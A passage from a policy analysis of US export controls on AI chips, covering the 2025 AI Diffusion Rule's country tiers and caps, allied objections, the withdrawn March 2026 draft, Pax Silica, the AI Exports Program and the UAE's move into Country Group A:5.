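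Comparing laws might be easier for chips than for weapons in one respect, because the EU's members share a common list of controlled dual-use goods. American officials could assess that list once for all 27 countries, though they would still have to look at enforcement country by country.

The ally also gives up some control over its own trade. America's CoCom allies resented American re-export controls. Australia has adopted its own re-export control, and its companies still need US permission to send exempt American goods to a country outside AUKUS. Australia accepted these limits in return for easier access to American weapons technology. An ally that can already buy AI chips without a licence would have less reason to accept them, unless the United States threatened to take that access away.

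## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: a list of 18 favoured countries

In January 2025 BIS chose 18 favoured destinations for AI chips all at once and gave only two general reasons. By contrast, American officials compared Australia's and Britain's laws with conditions set by Congress before exempting the two countries from arms licensing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January, a week before Joe Biden left office. "Diffusion" means the spread of AI technology around the world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

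### A worldwide licence with exceptions

Earlier US rules had tried to keep even small numbers of AI chips from China and other countries of concern. This one dealt mainly with large numbers of chips going anywhere else. BIS argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. It also argued that exports carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer was trusted and the country was an ally with strong export controls. It therefore required a licence for AI chips to every destination in the world, then made exceptions that depended on the country:

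- **Listed destinations.** Most buyers in the 18 favoured places needed no licence.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the rest of Country Group D:5, and for companies with headquarters there.
- **Everywhere else.** Small orders needed no licence. Larger ones counted towards a national cap, unless the buyer had BIS's approval as a trusted data-centre operator.

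The rule also covered model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without training it again. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published them. Companies from the 18 listed destinations could still store such weights in most of the world if they met security standards.

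In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

### The 18 and the two reasons

The favoured destinations in Europe were Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

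BIS said it favoured the 18 countries because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because they had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States, its allies and partners. Later in the same document, where BIS explains the exception for model weights, it instead says that the ecosystem would encourage uses with significant economic benefits. A country could easily pass one version of the ecosystem test and fail the other.

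BIS did not mention a defence treaty in either reason. It also did not explain how it measured a country's safeguards or ecosystem, or which of the two had kept any particular country off the list.

The rule set conditions on chip sales to the 18 countries, although the White House announced that "no restrictions" would apply. Both the buyer and its ultimate parent company's headquarters had to be in listed destinations. A German company's data centre in Munich qualified, but a Polish company's data centre in the same city did not. BIS had thus combined the location test with a headquarters test, which this time affected companies from friendly countries as well as Chinese ones.

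The buyer also had to sign a certificate once, promising not to pass the chips to anyone from outside the listed destinations without permission, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. If the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS.

### Caps for everyone else

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), and the White House converted most of them into numbers of "advanced GPUs". Those numbers match the TPP of Nvidia's H100. The last column shows how many Rubin GPUs the same limits would have allowed.

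| Limit | TPP | H100s | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 5,600 |
| National cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 11,300 |
| National trusted operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| National trusted operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 11,300 |
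| National trusted operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 36,200 |

The rule was looser for small buyers in some countries than the one it replaced. The rack of 72 Rubin GPUs bound for Doha has a TPP of about 10 million, so its buyer could have imported two such racks a year without a licence under this rule. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, and notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP.

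Small orders did not count towards the national cap, which smugglers could have exploited. BIS added up purchases by all companies with the same ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. But thirty front companies with a hidden common owner could have bought 51,000 H100s a year, more than the national cap allowed over three years. The main check was a certificate in which each buyer declared what it had already received. BIS would have had copies of these certificates and could have checked them for suspicious patterns.

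Larger orders needed a licence. BIS presumed approval until a country reached its cap, then switched to a policy of denial. Every country in this group started with the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got as much as Malta, with about half a million. Exporters had to attach a purchase order for the actual number of chips, and most licences lasted one year. These conditions made it harder for one company to reserve a country's whole allowance without buying anything.

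A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule describes these assurances as security commitments. The White House also expected such governments to align their clean-energy policies with America's, though this has little to do with keeping chips from unauthorised users.

Chips bought by trusted operators did not count towards the national cap, so a country could have far more computing power than its cap suggested. By 2027, one operator with "national" status could have owned 320,000 H100s in a country whose cap was 50,000, and a country could have several such operators. BIS set the operators' limits at about the size of cluster that it thought developers would have needed a year earlier to train the most advanced models. These limits therefore mainly restricted how close any single operator outside the 18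 favoured countries could get to the frontier.

An operator that wanted national status had to show how it would prove that its chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times" to secure servers nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if a machine answers within one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometres away. This works only if the reply comes from the chip itself. A slow reply proves little, since networks also cause delays.

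### A French company builds in Warsaw

Suppose a French cloud company expected to own AI chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s and wanted to put some of them in a new data centre in Warsaw. The exception for listed destinations would not apply because Poland, unlike France, was not on the list. The company could import up to 1,700 H100s a year as small orders. For a larger site, it would probably apply for "universal" status, which was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 listed countries.

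1. **Application.** The company certifies that it meets BIS's security guidelines. Among other things, it needs guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and no windows around the servers. It has to vet staff for ties to China and remove its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. An outside assessor checks the security of its data centres every year. BIS aims to decide within 30 days.
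2. **Notice.** The company tells BIS about the Warsaw site 180 days before the first chips arrive.
3. **Limits.** It can put at most 7% of its computing power in any one unlisted country, which is 14,000 H100s in Poland. It can put at most 25%, or 50,000, in all unlisted countries together. If it fills its allowance in Poland, Portugal and Greece, it has 8,000 left for a fourth country.
4. **Use.** It can run AI models in Warsaw for its customers, but needs permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold there. It can also adapt an existing model of that size, as long as this takes no more than a quarter of the computing used for the original training.
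5. **Reports.** Twice a year it sends BIS a count of its chips at each facility.

An American company faced the same limits and also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

If 14,000 chips were too few, the French company could apply for national status in Poland, as a Polish company could. That status allowed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but covered only one country. BIS's guidelines also made it depend on an arrangement between the Polish and American governments, although another passage in the rule says only that BIS "may" seek assurances. BIS could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement, so a company with this status would have continued to depend on relations between the two governments to buy chips.

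The company's last option was an ordinary licence. BIS presumed approval for buyers headquartered in a listed destination, but the text is unclear on whether such an order would have counted towards Poland's cap.

### Which allies the list left out

Twelve of the 18 belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea also had defence treaties with the United States. The United States had no active treaty obligation to defend the other three: Ireland, New Zealand and Taiwan.

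The list left out 19 of America's 31 NATO partners, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and the three Baltic states. It included ten of the European Union's 27 members. Israel and Switzerland, which had no defence treaty with the United States but had long had access to its technology, were also left out.

BIS's existing list of trusted countries, Country Group A:5, included Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, but not Taiwan. Only six weeks earlier, BIS had also exempted 33 countries from its extended controls on chipmaking tools, and that list was different again:

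| Place | Defence treaty with the US | Exempt from tool controls, December 2024 | Favoured for AI chips, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Yes | No |
| Portugal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | No | Yes | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| Ireland | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes |

The two lists had different purposes. For chipmaking tools, BIS had to judge whether a government would stop its own companies from selling to China. For AI chips, it had to judge whether a country would keep the chips it bought. BIS might reasonably trust Taiwan on one but not the other. It is harder to see why BIS accepted Poland's export controls in December but found its safeguards too weak in January.

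Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reports a belief that the excluded countries all lacked laws against technology leaking to China and Russia. This is plausible for Israel. According to Globes, the United States had been asking since 2021 for rules on technology leakage as part of a bilateral agreement, and the Israeli government that began the process fell before it could sign. It explains Poland's exclusion poorly, because Poland applies the same EU list of controlled dual-use goods as Germany. American officials may have doubted how well Poland enforced its controls, but if so, they did not publish those doubts.

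The choice of European countries fits a Cold War pattern better. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025), an analysis from a Polish research institute, points out that the list left out every state that had joined the EU since 2004, along with Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Much like the Cold War embargo, the list contained 12 of America's 16 CoCom partners, five of the eight "cooperating countries", and Taiwan. Officials may have trusted the licensing offices they had worked with longest, but this does not explain why they left out Luxembourg, a founding member of CoCom, or Portugal and Greece, which had belonged since the early 1950s and were in the top tier for computers in 1996.

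The "ecosystem" test could explain why the list left out small countries with few AI companies. But New Zealand was on the list despite its size. Its close intelligence sharing with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia may have counted for more than its AI industry.

### Objections from excluded governments

Poland's government asked the United States for an explanation within a day of the announcement. In a letter to the speaker of the Polish parliament, Standerski (2025), a state secretary in the digital ministry, called Poland's exclusion from the top group incomprehensible and unacceptable. His ministry knew of no prior consultation with Poland. When Polish diplomats met American embassy staff on 14 January, the Americans could not say which factors had kept Poland out. Two days later, a State Department official suggested that Washington might review the decision but gave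 no details.

Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that Standerski told Polish radio the country was using less than 10% of its limit, and that the cap would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next. He worried about the long term, and that investors might choose a country without a cap. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that second-tier countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence, which was a reasonable reading given the rule's limits on training.

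The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Virkkunen told Standerski that she had also phoned the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market. Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint in a question to the Commission, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

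The complaint also had a practical basis. Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but the rule would in effect have created an American export control on the border between Germany and Poland. A German company that bought chips under the exception had to promise not to send them to a Polish company without American permission.

Switzerland's economic affairs office began talks with the American authorities. Swiss universities rely heavily on AI chips, but the country's largest research supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, equal to only about a fifth of the national cap. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, an associate director of the centre that runs Alps, told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for now, but that lasting restrictions could affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had not yet set limits for those years.

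Olga Baranova, who heads the Swiss science and technology association CH++, argued in Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland's access to AI chips* that Switzerland had to demonstrate its reliability and offer more guarantees. But the Swiss AmCham, a chamber of commerce for Swiss and American companies, complained in its newsletter that nobody had explained the basis for the categories. Without that explanation, Swiss officials could not know which guarantees would be enough.

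Israel's defence ministry began speeding up its purchases before the rule took effect, according to Globes. BIS had tried to discourage this by counting exports towards the caps from 13 January, four months before companies had to comply. In February, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised Israel's place on the list with the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said afterwards that the Americans planned to change it. Globes was more sceptical and expected the United States to demand something in return.

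### Objections from Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, immediately called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). In a statement, Nvidia argued that the rule would restrict mainstream computing, which companies and universities used in fields such as health care and farming. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for these chips, so it stood to lose sales. It also overlooked the rule's exception for small orders, which would have covered most universities.

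Microsoft responded later, after Donald Trump had become president. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a trip to Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres. He wrote that the rule left Poland's leaders asking why they were in the second tier, just as the Trump administration was urging Europe to buy more American goods. Microsoft could have applied for universal status and kept building in Poland, up to the 7% limit. Poland's cap therefore mattered less to Microsoft than to Polish operators, though the company would have had to stay within the limits in every unlisted country.

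Smith also warned that the caps would help China. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) reports him saying that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries that they could not rely on the United States. China could probably win some goodwill this way without selling any chips. Whether it could also have supplied the countries that reached their caps depends on how many good chips Huawei can make.

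### How officials defended the rule

On the day it released the rule, the White House argued that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were small enough to need no licence, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. The Polish and Swiss figures support this for the short term, since neither country was near its cap. They are weaker evidence for 2027, because the national cap stayed fixed while developers were building much larger clusters.

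Raimondo said officials had considered both the capabilities of America's adversaries and allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI. Matthew Borman, a senior export control official, said the rule created "paths" for trusted partners to use the technology. Poland could have doubled its cap by signing assurances, and Polish companies could have applied for national status. These options are a fair answer to the claim that the rule shut such countries out, but they do not explain why Poland had to use them when Spain did not.

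The two sides also disagreed about consultation. The White House said it had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress from both parties, and foreign allies. Senator Ted Cruz complained that officials had drafted the rule without input from Congress or American companies. Both accounts may be partly true, because officials can discuss a policy's aims widely without showing anyone the list of countries. Poland seems to have learned its status under the rule from the announcement.

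### Never enforced

The Trump administration did not rescind the rule at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), as it stood on 25 February, still listed the same 18 destinations. A heading below them, for countries that had given assurances in return for a higher cap, had no countries under it.

Yudilevich reports in *Chaos in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies* that on 7 May 2025, eight days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Commerce Department spokeswoman said a "much simpler rule" would replace it. BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule, but did not remove it from the regulations until 19 November 2026. For a year and a half, the regulations still required a licence to export AI chips to any country, and exporters relied on an announcement that they could ignore this requirement. When BIS removed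 the rule, it noted that it had never enforced it.

The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether country caps reduce smuggling. Smith's prediction that caps would drive buyers to China also remains untested, since no country ever reached one. It is also unclear how many governments would have signed assurances. The empty list in February 2025 is weak evidence, because governments had had only six weeks and many were waiting to see what Trump would do.

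The reactions show that publishing a list of favoured countries offends those left off it even before the limits affect anyone. Poland protested at every level from its embassy in Washington to the European Commission, although it had used less than a tenth of its cap. A single cap for all countries might have caused less offence, but it would also have limited Japan and Britain. BIS could have reduced the offence without limiting them by publishing what a country had to do to join the 18.

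The list also seems to have given governments a reason to tighten their controls. By February 2025, officials in Israel's finance ministry were holding talks on the safeguards that the United States had wanted since 2021, even though nobody had officially told them why Israel was off the list. Once BIS dropped the rule, Israel no longer needed those safeguards to escape the cap.

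## Access by negotiation: assurances, investment and the Pax Silica declaration

When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Trump administration promised a replacement, but it bargained with governments one at a time rather than drawing up a new list of favoured countries. It started with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which agreed to invest in the United States. In March 2026 journalists reported that the Commerce Department was considering a similar approach for almost every country, including America's closest allies.

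A buyer can look up whether its country is on a list, but negotiated access depends on what the buyer's government offers and what American officials want at the time. Those officials may want security measures, such as inspections, but they may also want money.

### The draft rule of March 2026

Bloomberg's *US Considers Requiring Permits for Nvidia, AMD Global AI Chip Sales* and a Reuters report by Alper and Nellis disclosed the draft on 5 March. It would have required a licence to export AI chips to almost any country, when existing rules required one for about 40. The licensing process would have depended on how many chips the buyer wanted, measured in GB300s, Nvidia's latest chip at the time.

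Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15 petaflops on dense 4-bit matrices, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100.

| Order, in GB300s | Equivalent in H100s | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 3,800 | Simple review, with some exemptions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | 3,800 to 760,000 | Clearance before applying for a licence; possibly site visits and disclosure of the buyer's business model |
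| Over 200,000, for one company in one country | Over 760,000 | Security promises from the host government and "matching" investment in American AI |

Bloomberg mentions a role for the buyer's government only in the largest orders, but according to Reuters, companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would also have needed government assurances. For the largest orders, Reuters describes investment and security guarantees as alternatives, while Bloomberg says that the United States would have demanded both. If they were alternatives, a country could have invested instead of improving its safeguards.

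A small order could be exempt only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked to other chips. This would have prevented the kind of clustering that weakened the 1990s computer limits, but it would also have made the exemption useless to a university that wanted to train one model on several hundred chips.

The threshold for the largest orders had a gap because it applied to each company separately in each country. Bloomberg compares the threshold to a contract under which Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, plans to provide Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s. Nscale is spreading the chips over four sites in the United States and Europe, so it could have stayed well below the threshold in each country.

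The draft did not specify how much investment would count as "matching". The United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it invested at home. On those terms, a company that wanted to spend $10 billion on a data centre in France would have had to raise another $10 billion for American projects. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* overstates the cost when it concludes that this would make the chips twice as expensive. The company would own something in return for the extra money, and the American projects might be profitable.

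### How close allies would have fared

The 2025 rule let most buyers in 18 favoured destinations import AI chips without a licence. Tom's Hardware points out that under the draft, buyers in those destinations would have needed clearance for more than 1,000 GB300s. The table compares a German company building in Munich with a Polish company building in Warsaw.

| Order | German company, 2025 rule | Polish company, 2025 rule | Either company, March 2026 draft |
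|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | No licence | Licence, counted towards Poland's cap | Simple review or exemption |
| 50,000 GB300s | No licence | Above Poland's cap; possible by 2027 as a trusted operator | Clearance, then a licence |
| 250,000 GB300s | No licence | Above every limit up to 2027 | Licence, if the government gives security promises and the investment follows |

The draft would have been worse for the German company, whatever the size of its order. It was looser in some ways for the Polish company, since it set no national cap and made an order of 250,000 chips possible. It would also have ended Poland's complaint about being in a lower class than Germany, because both would have had to ask for permission.

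The speed at which officials handled applications would have mattered a great deal, because long negotiations would have disrupted construction plans, as Bloomberg notes. The United Arab Emirates waited months for its first licences after announcing its deal.

### What the Commerce Department said, and why the draft failed

The Commerce Department confirmed on the day of the reports that officials were discussing new rules, but denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it had "successfully advanced exports" through its Middle East agreements, and that officials were discussing how to formalise that approach.

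The White House was less supportive. Bloomberg cites an Axios report in which a White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's statements on export controls or his administration's aim of encouraging American AI exports. Another official called it "a very, very early set of ideas", according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

Eight days later, on 13 March, the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates the review of federal regulations, showed that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft. The government gave no reason. The most likely explanation is opposition in the White House, because the official had objected to the draft's whole direction, not to details that Commerce could have fixed. Investors also disliked the draft, but Nvidia's shares fell by no more than 1.9% that day, probably too small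 a drop to explain the withdrawal.

After the withdrawal, most allies' own companies still needed no licence. The United States kept negotiating with countries that did need licences. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

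### Pax Silica

While Commerce was negotiating over chips, the State Department was building Pax Silica, a coalition meant to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. It covers minerals, energy, chipmaking, data centres and shipping as well as finished chips. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries as founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

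Four of America's six founding partners had defence treaties with it, but America seems to have chosen them more for what each could contribute. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025), the economist Ruben Durante explains that Japan and South Korea brought advanced chipmaking, Australia minerals, Britain standards-setting and intelligence ties, and Israel AI and defence technology. He calls Singapore a "trusted node" because of its strong governance, logistics and data centres.

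The group grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, at a summit in Washington where Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Kazakhstan and several others also joined. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and reports criticism that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada is one of America's oldest allies, so membership is a poor guide to which countries the United States trusts.

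The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories say that they want to:

- reduce "excessive dependencies" and buy from reliable suppliers;
- cooperate on investment security and respond to dumping and overcapacity;
- build trusted networks and data centres;
- cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology.

In the passage closest to a promise about chips, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The passage does not define a trusted partner, set a deadline or mention export licences. The declaration does not require anyone to adopt American export controls. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese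 state newspaper Global Times that relays European press reports.

On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which deals more directly with protecting technology. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration provides for five working groups, one of them on technology security. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that participants had agreed to treat the security of chip designs, chipmaking tools and ports as a shared responsibility, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*). The same article says the declaration created no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China.

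Signing either text does not change whether a country needs a licence. The last column below shows the licence requirement in early December 2026 for a company that wants to install the chips in the country where it is headquartered.

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Licence needed for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
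| Canada | No | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 19 November |

The State Department announced that Singapore, a founding member, had signed the second declaration. Four days later, Singapore came under the licence requirement. Qatar had signed both declarations by the time Commerce announced the country's chip deal, so signing them had evidently not removed the need for a separate agreement.

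Membership may still help a government informally, by giving its officials regular contact with the Americans who influence licensing. The projects could also matter more than the declarations. At the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Helberg described membership, policy and projects as the initiative's three lines of work. Bean found few tangible results by August 2026, but highlighted a pilot in Panama to modernise ports and customs, and suggested that its real-time tracking of goods could help enforce export controls. Tracking would help most while chips are in transit but, like Cold War import certificates, would not by itself show who was using them a year later.

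### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. The programme selects sellers rather than countries. Groups of companies put together packages covering the whole range of AI technology, from chips and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats then offer the approved packages to foreign buyers.

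Commerce also considered assessing buyers. In October 2025 it asked in the Federal Register whether it should create a "trusted partner" programme for foreign countries or companies, how to certify them and what benefits they should get. That status could have become the closest thing to an official definition of an ally for AI exports. The call for proposals that followed, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), contains detailed tests for sellers but no trusted partner status for countries.

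The lead company in each group must be American. No member may come from a "country of concern" or be controlled by one. Commerce presumes that the hardware meets its requirement for American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States. A foreign company can supply the largest share of the hardware, or the AI models, only in exceptional cases and only for its own country. A French developer's model could therefore be the main model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco.

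Suppose one of these groups wants to sell a package to a ministry in Vietnam, where AI chips need a licence. American diplomats can introduce the group to the ministry and refer it to federal lenders. When the chipmaker applies for an export licence, officials may review the application ahead of others. They can still refuse it, since approval of a package "does not guarantee" a licence. If the same group sells to a company in Japan, faster review doesn't help, because that sale needs no licence.

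The call for proposals also favors packages when American support could sway a customer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government seriously considering Huawei may therefore get more attention than one that would never buy Chinese chips, which could give buyers an incentive to keep Huawei under consideration. This makes sense as a way to win customers, but it is nearly the opposite of rewarding loyal allies.

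Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The programme now has "SI" in its name. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had argued in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of endorsing deals that companies would pursue anyway. Companies have a reason to seek support for sales they already expect to make, so a count of approved packages or signed deals will not show whether the programme led to deals that companies would not otherwise have pursued.

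### The EU's promise to buy chips and protect them

The European Union had already linked chips to security in a trade deal with the United States. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to avoid leaks to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavor to facilitate such exports" once those requirements were in place.

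At $40,000 a chip, $40 billion would buy a million chips, enough for five data centres at the March draft's highest threshold. But the statement gave no deadline for the purchases. Companies and national governments, not the EU's institutions, would make most of them, and many would have bought Nvidia's chips without the statement.

The security commitment was also vague. The statement did not specify whether the EU would only match American requirements by controlling exports of the same chips, or would also restrict sales to Chinese-owned companies inside Europe or limit what Chinese customers can rent from European data centres. National governments decide on individual export licences, so the Commission could not deliver consistent enforcement by itself.

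The US offer in return was worth little at the time. BIS had announced three months earlier that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so European-owned companies could already import AI chips into the EU without a licence. The offer would have mattered more under new restrictions, which the March 2026 draft would have imposed less than seven months after the joint statement. Neither press account mentions an exemption for the EU.

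The EU then added advanced computing chips to its export control list in September 2025. This fits the promise, but it is weak evidence that the trade deal worked, because the EU was also adopting controls that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU also signed Pax Silica, which the European Commission presented as a way to strengthen both supply chains and Europe's own "tech sovereignty". Neither step amounts to adopting the full set of American requirements.

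Some member states do not want to go that far. France was among the strongest critics of joining Pax Silica and called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao. According to 观察者网, the Financial Times reported in November that some governments feared the American proposals were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. The newspaper still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration that week.

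### Security conditions or a price?

Critics of the March draft suspected the United States would use its control over chips to extract money and trade concessions. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI data centres more secure. But he thought requiring licences everywhere was too broad and raised concerns about officials using the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, also disliked the prospect of tying AI access to trade negotiations.

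There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports in retaliation for digital services taxes, which have nothing to do with smuggling. The UAE's licences depended on its investment in the United States, but that investment does not make it harder to smuggle chips out of the UAE. The draft also left the investment ratio open, so officials could have asked each country for as much as they thought it would invest.

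Investment has one plausible security benefit, which is that a larger share of the world's AI computing power stays in the United States if buyers pay for more data centres there. The Biden administration had the same aim. It had also hoped for clean-energy commitments, so the practice of adding unrelated requests predates the Trump administration, which made money a much larger part of the bargain.

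The case for negotiation is that officials can ask for more than they could require of every country on a list. Under the 2025 rule, a German buyer had to provide little more than a signed certificate. Under the draft, American officials could have asked to visit the buyer's data centre, which Germany did not allow for computers in the 1990s. Bloomberg reports that the United States allowed some Nvidia shipments to the UAE on condition that the buyers not serve any Chinese AI company. At the time, American rules did not generally forbid data centres from renting chips to such companies.

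Officials can also adapt the conditions to each country's risks, whereas a single list of favoured countries treats them all alike. A government with good customs enforcement but many Chinese cloud customers needs different safeguards from one with weak enforcement and few such customers.

Export rules, as well as negotiation, can lead governments to strengthen their safeguards. Congress set conditions in law for the AUKUS exemption, and Britain and Australia changed their controls to meet them. Israel began working on its safeguards after the Diffusion Rule left it off the list. In both cases, the governments had something specific to gain. Pax Silica and the EU-US statement offered much less because they called for cooperation without changing anyone's access to chips. They have produced mostly general commitments.

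Another advantage of published conditions is that outsiders can check whether a country met them. When officials negotiate security and investment together and do not publish all the terms, it is hard to tell which persuaded them to approve a sale. It would be easier to tell if officials refused any sale that failed a published security standard, however much the buyer was willing to invest, and negotiated over investment only with buyers that had met the standard.

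An investment condition also favours rich countries over careful ones. Fudan University puts the UAE's pledge to invest in American energy and AI projects at about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That is more than Poland's annual economic output, but the size of a pledge doesn't show which country would keep better track of its chips.

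## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: security partners given different access

In July 2026 the US government moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from two of its groups of concern into Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly NATO countries. Saudi companies still need licences for AI chips, although Saudi Arabia had also negotiated with Washington over the chips, signed a defence agreement, promised huge investments and gained an official ally title that the UAE lacks.

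The UAE moved up the list, but BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going there and exempted only government agencies and ten named companies.

### What membership of A:5 is worth

The main benefit of A:5 is License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in June 2011. BIS's *Proposed Enhancements and Simplification of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2023) describes it as a way to ease trade with America's "closest allies and partners".

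Suppose an American company wants to sell thermal imaging cameras to a German factory. An ordinary licence takes about 40 days on average and covers a fixed quantity. If the factory later wants to pass the cameras to a German company not named on the licence, it needs a new authorisation. Under STA, the American company can ship the same day, in any quantity, and the factory can generally pass the cameras on within Germany. In return, the factory signs a statement before delivery, promising not to send the cameras to a prohibited user or destination and to give the US government its records of what happened to them. In either case, American officials can ask to inspect the cameras.

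Companies use STA less than BIS hoped. In the 2022 fiscal year, 10% of the licence applications BIS reviewed were for deals that already qualified for STA. For military items, the figure was 26%. BIS acknowledges the drawback that buyers cannot use another common exception to re-export goods received under STA.

Most buyers in A:5 countries needed no licence for AI chips, so these exports did not depend on STA. Joining A:5 would normally have opened the chip trade to the whole UAE, so BIS had to write a special clause to prevent that.

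### How countries got onto the list

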